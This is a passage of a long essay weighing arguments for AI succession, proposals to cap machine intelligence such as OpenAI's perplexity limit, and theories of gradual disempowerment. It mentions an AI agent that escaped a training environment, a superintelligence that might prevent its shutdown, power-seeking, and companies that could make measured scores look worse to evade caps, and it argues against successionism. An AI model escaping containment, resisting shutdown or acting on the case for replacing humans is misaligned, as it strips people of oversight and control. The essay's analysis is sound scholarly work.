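Patel accepted all four steps, but two of them are open to doubt. Governments that disagree about how to run the world can still agree on a single issue, as they did in 1987 when they decided to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to restrain because it is more valuable and countries could cheat more easily, but an agreement is still possible. Intelligence also does not always bring power. For example, physicists built the atomic bomb, but politicians decided how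 to use it. Sutton could reply that physicists are at most slightly more intelligent than politicians, whereas the large gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees did give humans power over chimpanzees.

Belief in inevitability may also be partly self-fulfilling, because people who could stop a project won't try if they all think nobody can. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people in the industry expect this because they feel it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Teslo met one of them, an employee of a large AI lab who did not want an AI to rule humanity but could see no other outcome.

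However, competition might have the same effect even without the belief. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who observes that organisations end up hastening machine intelligence whatever their original goal, because those that bet on it have done best.

Succession could be inevitable without being good. Death is inevitable too, and doctors still try to postpone it. Like Sutton, Butler thought machine supremacy was "simply a question of time", but he concluded that people should smash the machines. To argue from his prediction that people should welcome succession, Sutton needs a further premise about value.

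Sutton could instead argue, on practical grounds, that resisting an inevitable succession wastes effort and causes conflict. But he told Patel that some forms of succession would be better than others, and if so, people have good reason to influence which one they get. Patel compared Sutton's openness to change with that of a Russian in the 1900s who agrees that the tsar is ruling badly but would still want to know what kind of revolution was coming before supporting it.

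### Whether greater intelligence has greater value

The missing premise might be that more intelligent beings matter more, or make the universe better by existing. If so, and if machines will be far more intelligent than people, a future that belongs to them would be better than a human one. Land takes an extreme form of this view, holding that intelligence is the only goal worth having. He rejects the common assumption that a highly intelligent machine could pursue any goal, and argues that a mind serious about any goal would put improving its own intelligence first.

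People do not usually value one another by intelligence. Hospitals give pain relief according to how much patients suffer, not how clever they are. Intelligence may also exist without conscious experience. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a civilisation full of technological wonders with nobody to enjoy them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". If machines that feel nothing replaced humanity, nothing would matter to anyone again, however many problems the machines solved.

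A successionist can answer that people do value most humans above most mice, partly because humans have richer minds. Machines might have experiences as far beyond human ones as human experiences are beyond a mouse's. This is a much better argument, but it rests on the value of experience rather than intelligence, so it depends on whether machines can be conscious. Nobody knows whether they can, and a machine's skill at research or strategy does not settle this. The argument also shows at most that it would be good for such machines to exist. It gives no reason for humans to disappear unless there is too little room for both.

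Davis instead argues that building superintelligence would be humanity's purpose. A finch's curved beak has the purpose of cracking nuts, she argues, even though nobody designed it, because nut-cracking explains why such beaks exist and is what finches use them for. She reasons similarly about humans, since building superintelligence would be the most important thing they ever did. But finches have curved beaks because their ancestors survived by cracking nuts. No human ancestor survived by building a superintelligence, so doing so cannot explain why humans exist, as Davis's standard requires.

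Davis also recognises that a purpose need not be worth having. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food, which would explain why they existed but would hardly make their lives meaningful. Davis thinks building superintelligence is different because greater minds could find whatever meaning the universe contains. But she admits that the machines might pursue their own goals and destroy humanity out of indifference, as people destroy ant colonies to build houses. She calls her view a bet, and gives little reason to think that such indifferent machines would look for meaning.

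### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Successionists can also liken favouring humans to racism. It is wrong to favour someone merely for belonging to one's own race, and being human, or made of flesh, looks like just another group membership, so it would also be wrong to favour a human future over an equally good machine one. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" for worrying about humanity's survival. Sutton warned Patel against a feeling of "entitlement" that comes from having been here first, and has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

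The history of science seems to lend this some support. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, describe AI as the fourth in a series of blows to human self-importance. Copernicus removed humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin removed them from the summit of life, and Freud showed that the conscious self is not in control of its own mind. AI now challenges the belief that humans rank highest in intelligence. Cambria and colleagues expect this to feel more personal than the earlier shifts because people use AI every day to write, translate and solve problems. They do not claim that machines are cognitively superior in general or conclude that machines should take over.

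The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued that blows to humanity's status, such as Copernicus's discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun, need not weaken people's loyalty to one another. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006 after his death, he agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe. But he held that nothing else does either, since the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. People care about human beings from a human point of view, the only one they can start from, and that concern does not depend on the Earth's position.

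Williams then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study humanity carefully and conclude that the world would be better without it. Some people might feel obliged to agree and help remove humanity. Williams thought the right question to ask these people was "Which side are you on?" A person may resist the aliens without first proving them wrong, much as a parent may save their own child from a fire without proving that the child is worth more than the neighbour's.

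The philosopher Peter Singer objected that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it serves to silence doubts about their own side. Williams had already answered that racists typically feel they must support their preference with claims about the other group, such as that its members are stupid or dangerous, whereas "he's a human being" works as a reason on its own. This describes how people argue more than it shows they are right, and a racist who stopped making such claims but kept the preference would be no better.

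Loyalty also has limits. A parent may save their own child first but may not steal another child's medicine. Williams's argument therefore gives people a reason not to step aside for machines, but it does not justify mistreating them. If machines turned out to be conscious, people could protect them from cruelty and still keep decision authority. Keeping that authority would be hard to defend if the machines were people's moral equals in every way, because permanently excluding millions of equals from power is what made apartheid unjust. People can still avoid this problem by not building such machines, which would not wrong the machines because they would never exist.

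### Whether machines are humanity's children

Moravec and Sutton hope to avoid the problem of loyalty by extending that loyalty to machines. Parents do not usually resent children who surpass them, and they expect to leave the world to their children. They argue that if machines are humanity's children, people should feel the same about them. Davis adds that today's AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they inherit human culture even though they have no human genes. She compares the makers of these systems to immigrants who left their own cultures behind to give their children a better life.

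Moravec had another reason for thinking biology does not matter. He imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain bit by bit with a computer simulation, while the patient stays awake and notices no change. If the patient survives this, he argued, then a person is a pattern and not a particular body. But even if he was right, the argument covers only machines that continue the pattern of an actual person, which a system trained on the writing of millions of people does not do.

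Kinship is not enough either. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet people would not happily leave the world to a generation of Nazis. Parents can usually trust their children with the future because they share basic human needs and feelings, and because parents spend years raising them. Patel therefore suggested giving machines good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. When Sutton asked whether everyone agrees on any values, Patel replied that people teach their children to be decent without having settled that question. Machines also differ from children in an important way, because children replace parents who would have died anyway, while machines could replace the children too.

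Most people have also never agreed to let machines succeed humanity, which is a problem for Sutton because he told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Teslo asks whether most of humanity has consented to a handover, and her question applies even more strongly to replacement. Successionists can reply that no generation has ever consented to the changes that shaped it. Nobody asked English villagers whether they wanted the Industrial Revolution, and requiring everyone's permission would have stopped it. Sutton also observes that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons.

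However, people with little influence over a technology have not agreed to have none. Villagers had little say over steam engines, but they and their descendants could later form unions, win the vote and pass laws about factories. People could not correct the result of a complete succession by machines, so the case for asking them first is stronger than it was for steam engines.

### Whether delay costs lives

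About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligent machines could cure most diseases, each year of delay might result in tens of millions of preventable deaths. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and compares the deaths to murder.

Whether haste saves lives depends on how a delay would change the risk of disaster. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would end all deaths at once if it went well and kill all 8 billion people if it went badly. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. If researchers could use the year to lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, they would save 80 million lives on average, so it would be worth waiting. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.75 percentage points.

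In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom replies that waiting is not safe for people alive today, who will all die anyway without a radical advance in medicine. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal illness. If someone has 40 years left and success would give them 1,000, even a 90% risk of immediate death leaves them with 100 years on average. Building superintelligence may therefore be better than never building it, even at a very large risk. The argument still allows for delay as long as each year of safety work lowers the risk by enough.

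These calculations count benefits to people alive now, so they favour fast progress that keeps those people alive and give no support to replacing them. A successionist would have to count the future machines' lives instead, and then speed matters even less. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every second of delay in settling space forgoes a vast number of possible lives. But space will remain habitable for billions of years, so lowering the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who wants conscious, flourishing successors should therefore be willing to wait a long time to make sure that they are conscious.

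### Merging into one intelligence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks it is a mistake to set humans and machines against each other. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he places AI among the "major evolutionary transitions" that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified. In these transitions, entities that could once reproduce alone combine into a larger one that reproduces only as a whole. The parts divide up the work, and a new way of storing and passing on information appears. Single cells combined into animals this way, and solitary insects formed colonies.

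Agüera y Arcas argues that humans have been merging with machines since the Industrial Revolution, when coal-powered engines allowed far more people to live than farming alone could feed. He also thinks humanity is already superintelligent as a group. Most individuals do not know how a flush toilet works, but together people have built cities and aircraft. He concludes that AI models "are human intelligence" because they are compressed versions of this shared knowledge, so on this view they are not replacing humans. Earlier transitions did not usually wipe out the older forms of life, and bacteria still thrive alongside animals.

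A smaller partner that combines with something larger can still lose its independence. Mitochondria, which power human cells, descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges the danger, writing that "dependency is vulnerability". His example is a nuclear weapon that detonates high above the United States and destroys most of its electronics. The country would have coped in 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, but today supply chains would collapse and huge numbers of people would die.

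The merger view is a more plausible description of the present than replacement, because people and AI systems now work together and depend on each other. But it leaves open which part of the combined intelligence will set the goals. Humans could be part of it without controlling what it does.

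## Arguments for keeping humanity in charge, and proposals to cap machine intelligence

Someone who rejects succession may want humans to remain the most capable thinkers, or may accept being outthought as long as humans have the final say. The usual reasons for keeping humans in charge are safety, self-government, dignity and the value of understanding the world one lives in. Safety is the main reason for limiting how intelligent machines become, while self-government and dignity mostly support giving humans the final say.

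### Safety

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out a safety argument in *The Problem*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. They argue that machine ability will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligent machine would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. They expect human extinction if such a machine is built with current methods. They also think machines could surpass people quickly, as happened in the board game Go, where machines went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

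Two members of the group, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, make a similar case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training with evolution to explain why a machine's goals would be wrong. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, developers can reward a machine for what it does in training without knowing what it will pursue once it has new options.

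The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that a machine with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, just as a bank can employ a cashier with strange ambitions provided the cashier does not steal. If Carlsmith is right, extinction is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares think. But the situations that matter most are those in which a machine could seize power, and developers cannot safely test a machine by giving it a real chance to do so.

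The safety argument is also conditional, because it would no longer justify limiting a superintelligent machine's intelligence if researchers could show that the machine was safe.

### Self-government

John Stuart Mill considered the political version of this case, a perfectly good and wise despot, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He still objected to "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He thought that people who never decide anything important lose the ability to think about public affairs and eventually stop caring about them.

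The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for keeping humans in charge that applies even if people stay alert. He argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. People who lived well under a superintelligent machine would likewise depend on its goodwill. The political philosopher David Estlund responds to anyone who claims authority because of their expertise, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By this reasoning, the machine's better judgment would not give it a right to rule.

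Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decisions, since an ignorant jury wrongs a defendant even if it follows the correct procedure. This is a good objection to keeping humans in charge. If a machine could set vaccine policy far better than any minister, a country that insisted on the minister's judgment would let some of its citizens die for the sake of self-government.

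However, a self-governing country can delegate. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and they can repeal the laws that gave the banks this power. A country could likewise let a machine set vaccine policy and still govern itself, as long as it could take the task back. The argument from self-government therefore requires that people can reverse what they have delegated, not that they are the best thinkers. Reversing it becomes harder if nobody else can do the task any more.

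### Dignity and understanding

A more plausible threat to human dignity than being outthought by machines is that people might have no part in the decisions that shape their lives, and keeping decision authority would address that. Dignity has never depended on being clever. Being outthought can still hurt, as it did for Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players. He retired in 2019, three years after losing to DeepMind's AlphaGo, and explained that even the best human player would now rank below an entity nobody could defeat. But millions of people still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

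Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, worried more about human understanding. He published "How the Enlightenment Ends" in *The Atlantic* in 2018, after hearing a talk about a computer program that mastered Go. He argued that the printing press made the Age of Reason possible by spreading knowledge that people could examine and build on. He feared that AI might undo this by producing results nobody intended, changing how people think, or reaching its goals without being able to explain how. Societies could then lose the ability to interpret their world in terms meaningful to them. He called AI "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy" and wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

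Most people during the Enlightenment understood very little science, so Kissinger's worry makes more sense if it concerns collective understanding. Some people could explain the new discoveries, and others could learn enough to challenge their explanations. Such understanding matters in politics too, because a minister who can say only that a machine recommended a tax cannot justify it to the people who must pay it.

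This is a real loss, but it must be weighed against what opaque machines can offer. A parent with a sick child would presumably choose a cure that nobody understands over an explanation of why no cure exists. Kissinger wanted the US government to make AI a priority and suggested a presidential commission, but he did not ask for a ban.

### Proposals not to build superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops anyone from developing more powerful AI. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and they want countries to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails.

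A limit of eight chips is very low. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for a year at 40% of their top speed, would perform about 10^23 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them about a thousand years. But better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third each year, then in a little over six years, eight chips could reach in one year the ability that would now take them a thousand. So a treaty that limited chips but not research might not work for long.

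The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is less specific. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the public could refuse even a machine that scientists considered safe.

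The signatories do not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met. The first condition may also be hard to satisfy without building something close to a superintelligence, since tests on weaker machines may not show how a much stronger one behaves. Supporters can reply that regulators also ask for evidence before a company opens a nuclear power station, and that if the company cannot get that evidence, it should not build the station.

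In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, tries to define more exactly what to forbid. He describes dangerous AI as combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a program that predicts protein structures very well but does nothing else. To prevent the full combination, he proposes caps of about 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it, along with strict legal liability for developers.

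Aguirre's distinction would preserve many of the benefits of AI, but the training cap may already be too loose. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that his company, Anthropic, had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world at the time, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A cap of 10^27 operations would have allowed all of these models.

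A few critics think safety is the wrong place to start. Rowson (2026), in *AGI*, finds it ironic that the usual plan relies on people to choose the right goals for AI when they have already chosen the wrong one by trying to build artificial general intelligence at all. This objection would apply even if the machines were safe.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose letting machines surpass people, but only by a limited amount. OpenAI sees empowering people and keeping them in control as a reason to limit AI as well as to build it. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

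One proposal has two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

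Altman and Brockman claim that safety in the usual sense would not be enough. They warn that even if AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had the aims people wanted it to have, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). A four-year-old with devoted parents is in a similar position, because the child may be very well looked after but does not run the household.

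Suppose an aligned machine proposes to rebuild a country's financial system, and no human can follow its reasons. The government can approve the plan but cannot compare it with the alternatives. If the machine has misjudged what people want, they will learn this only from the results, when it may be too late to go back. Control requires people to notice mistakes and change course, which depends on their understanding as well as on the machine's alignment.

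A perfectly aligned machine might want people to stay in control, and so explain itself patiently and avoid plans that they could not reverse. But people would then have control only because the machine chose to give it to them, as in Pettit's example of the kind master. They would also have to be sure that the machine was perfectly aligned, which would be harder to check the further its intelligence exceeded theirs. The claim is therefore plausible, but it does not establish how large a gap in intelligence would be too large.

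Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The education researcher Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's principles as an elaborate way of having no limits. This is too harsh on the idea of a changing limit, since a speed limit is still a limit if the authorities raise it when the road improves. But a limit on AI would need a specific value and someone other than the companies to enforce it.

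OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any training run of a leading model that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument based on evidence, like the ones engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. The company admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings its own complex behaviour. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published a week earlier, calls for common measurements and a mechanism to connect national and international standards, with the United States in the lead.

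### How perplexity works

As a common measurement, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is a measure of how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

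perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability a model gives to the tokens in a text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

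Researchers usually report the average before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or just loss. OpenAI measured it on a set of its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. The company's newest models score under 0.8, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

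Assuming natural logarithms, the perplexity itself fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. This small difference compounds with every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model that scores 0.80 gives the real text almost 180 million times as much probability as one that scores 0.99.

Pachocki (2026) makes the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most of the methods that make AI useful only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Prediction might require intelligence because a model has to be able to do a sum to predict its last line reliably, and working out what a program is for helps it predict the next line of code.

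Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data. When the type of text, the way it was split into tokens and the network design were the same, models with equal loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value. Loss can also help developers forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training, so a company could in principle stop training before the model crossed a limit.

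### Whether perplexity can show that a machine is smarter than people

Measuring how far a machine exceeds people on this scale requires knowing where people are on it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attempted a similar measurement in 1951 by asking people to guess a text letter by letter. He estimated that a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters faces an uncertainty of 0.6 to 1.3 bits about the next one, equivalent to choosing among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters. His figures are for letters of ordinary English, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures for tokens of source code.

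Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues directly compared people with language models in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In one experiment, people guessed the next token of a text. People cannot assign probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens, so in a second experiment the researchers showed them two tokens at a time, asked how likely each was to be the real one, and estimated their perplexity from the answers. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, one of the smaller models in a family OpenAI released in 2020.

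Predicting the next token is an unusual task for people, who usually read for meaning, and the participants might have improved with practice. Even so, machines were ahead of people on this measure when few people would have called them smarter, since the GPT-3 models often failed at simple reasoning and arithmetic.

The score also partly reflects memory. People tend to read more slowly when a word surprises them, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with human reading times. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models, which had lower perplexity, matched reading times less closely than smaller ones. One reason was that the larger models predicted rare words, such as names, better than human readers could. They had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

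No perplexity score therefore corresponds to human intelligence, so Altman and Brockman cannot use perplexity to measure how smart a machine is "relative to people". If better education made people more capable, the limit they propose should loosen, but a model's score would not reflect this. Perplexity could at most track the progress of a company's models, and other tests would have to show what each improvement means. That is also difficult to establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

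Another problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve it further, especially with reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
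| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

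In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as it did among the best downloadable models overall. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading companies' own models, especially under a cap that made every other way of improving models more attractive.

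Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. In the worked example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Another model that gave the text the same probability but divided it into two tokens would have a perplexity of 8 instead of 4. Researchers can correct for this by measuring prediction per letter, but they would still need a common set of texts. Kaplan notes that each company currently uses its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the scores fall.

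Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions and how it divides its computing power. These measures suit Kaplan's narrower aim of stopping AI from improving itself without human oversight, but they also would not show how far machines exceed people.

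### Keeping only decision authority

Other proposals set no limit on machine intelligence. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined one that would slow AI development. VandeHei and Allen report that he wants mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Under his proposal, governments could block a model's training or release. Amodei opposes a general pause, so a company that passed every check could keep building more intelligent machines.

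Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model should accept being shut down, and should fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. These rules would apply however intelligent the model became. They would protect human decision authority only if training made the model follow them, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Russell worries that a superintelligent machine would foresee the off switch and prevent its use, so developers would still need to find out whether a model given these rules would accept shutdown.

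On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to make a similar commitment by agreeing that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call.

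Almost anyone who opposes succession could sign such a compact, but signatories could disagree about what human control requires. OpenAI could argue that it requires a limit on intelligence, and Microsoft that it requires obedient machines. A government that always followed a machine's advice could still claim to be in control because it was free to refuse.

### Objections to a cap

**A cap would be hard to enforce.** Code is easy to copy and hide, and a country that secretly broke an agreement might gain a great advantage. Inspectors could count chips more easily than search for code, because training a leading model currently requires large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that are visible from space. But their job would become harder as methods improved. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around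 the scale of pretraining could miss progress by other means, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

A limit on perplexity would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors would need access to the models. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a cap would give them a reason to cheat by making the scores worse. Kaplan warns that companies could shift the measured perplexity by changing how they arrange training or format the test. For instance, a company might leave some material out of pretraining and teach it later, so that the model seemed weaker when tested. Independent evaluators inside the company might notice this. Anthropic says it plans to admit some, but a company could ask evaluators to leave unless the law protects them.

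Calls for a cap may be marketing, since a company that warns about its product's immense power also advertises it. The Decoder found OpenAI's support for slowing development awkward next to its goal of building an automated AI researcher. However, Pachocki's figures gave competitors useful information, and Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment. These actions suggest that the concern is at least partly sincere, and a self-interested company can still make a good proposal. A better test of OpenAI's sincerity would be whether it supports a limit that stops its own next model, but that can't be tested until someone proposes a specific limit.

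If AI could cure diseases sooner, some people would die because of a cap. Whether the added safety is worth those deaths depends, as the arguments for haste do, on how much the delay lowers the risk of disaster. It also depends on what the cap covers. Yudkowsky and Soares would give up far more than Aguirre, who would let companies continue to build specialised medical systems. Aguirre's plan would still leave uncured any disease that only a general superintelligence could cure, though nobody knows how many such diseases there are.

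**Rules protect the companies that are already ahead.** David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Audits and risk assessments do have fixed costs that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers.

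A ceiling on capability would stop the leading companies first and let others catch up. The leaders might still gain, because they could sell their existing models for longer without spending billions on better ones. They would gain more if they could use stronger models privately while the law kept competitors from building their own, so a ceiling would have to cover internal models as well as those on sale.

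**Authority may mean little without understanding.** This objection applies mainly to people who would let machines surpass humanity as long as humans keep the final say. Suppose a machine sends a president a plan that no human can evaluate. The president can sign or refuse, but the machine's record is the only good reason to do either. If that record is excellent, the president will probably sign every time, and the machine will in effect be governing.

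Presidents already approve plans they do not understand. A president who signs a law to fund a bridge cannot check the engineering, but can ask engineers who do not work for the builder, and they can explain what would happen if the bridge were cheaper or stood somewhere else. If a machine were far more intelligent than any human, there might be no independent experts who could check its plans and explain the alternatives. A second machine could give another opinion, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

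Some real authority could survive even then. People can decide what they want without knowing how to get it, just as a patient can choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one without knowing surgery. They can also insist on trying a plan in one city first, and refuse any step they could not reverse. This works for plans whose results appear quickly and in a form people can judge, but it works badly for a plan to prevent a war over the next thirty years. The president cannot run a trial of such a plan, and if no war comes, nobody will know whether the plan prevented it.

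## Theories of how dependence becomes loss of control

A president who signs plans that nobody can evaluate has lost much of the power to govern, even though no machine has seized it. Since 1960, several writers have tried to explain how a whole society could reach this position through choices that each seemed sensible at the time. Together, their explanations form a chain of five steps:

1. People delegate a task to a machine because it does the task better.
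2. They stop practising, and newcomers never learn to do the task unaided.
3. Nobody can judge the machine's work any more.
4. Organisations that still insist on checking fall behind those that do not.
5. So much comes to depend on the machine that nobody can afford to switch it off.

Recent writers call the result gradual disempowerment, meaning that humans lose influence through many small delegations, without a sudden seizure of power. This loss of influence does not always require every step. For instance, experts who have kept all their skill may still be unable to judge a machine that works too fast for them.

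### Machines that act too fast to judge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried mainly about speed. He argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task, so their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

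An off switch preserves control only if people know when to use it. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared people in this situation to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

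Machines that learn make the problem worse. By 1960 a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. It adjusted how much weight it gave each feature of a position, so the programmer knew how it learned but could not foresee its tactics. Wiener concluded that human understanding has to keep pace with a machine's performance. He also doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He compared such a machine to a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, who he thought must often have dominated a less intelligent master.

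People can sometimes choose to slow a machine down. For example, a bank can make its software wait for a person to approve each large payment. But waiting costs money, so competition is part of Wiener's problem.

### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), saw that people could also lose their understanding of a program they had written themselves. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) discussed Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Unless Mathlab had a programming error, a user who doubted one of its results was disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory that others could examine. But governments and armies also relied on enormous patchworks of programming tricks that had no such theory behind them. His examples included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

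In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described how large programs become incomprehensible. A large team writes a program over many years, and by the time it comes into use, most of the original programmers have left. No individual or small group then understands the whole program, and the people who repair it add new patches without knowing everything the old ones do. Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, linked this incomprehensibility to trust, because people who cannot understand a system they depend on can only trust it.

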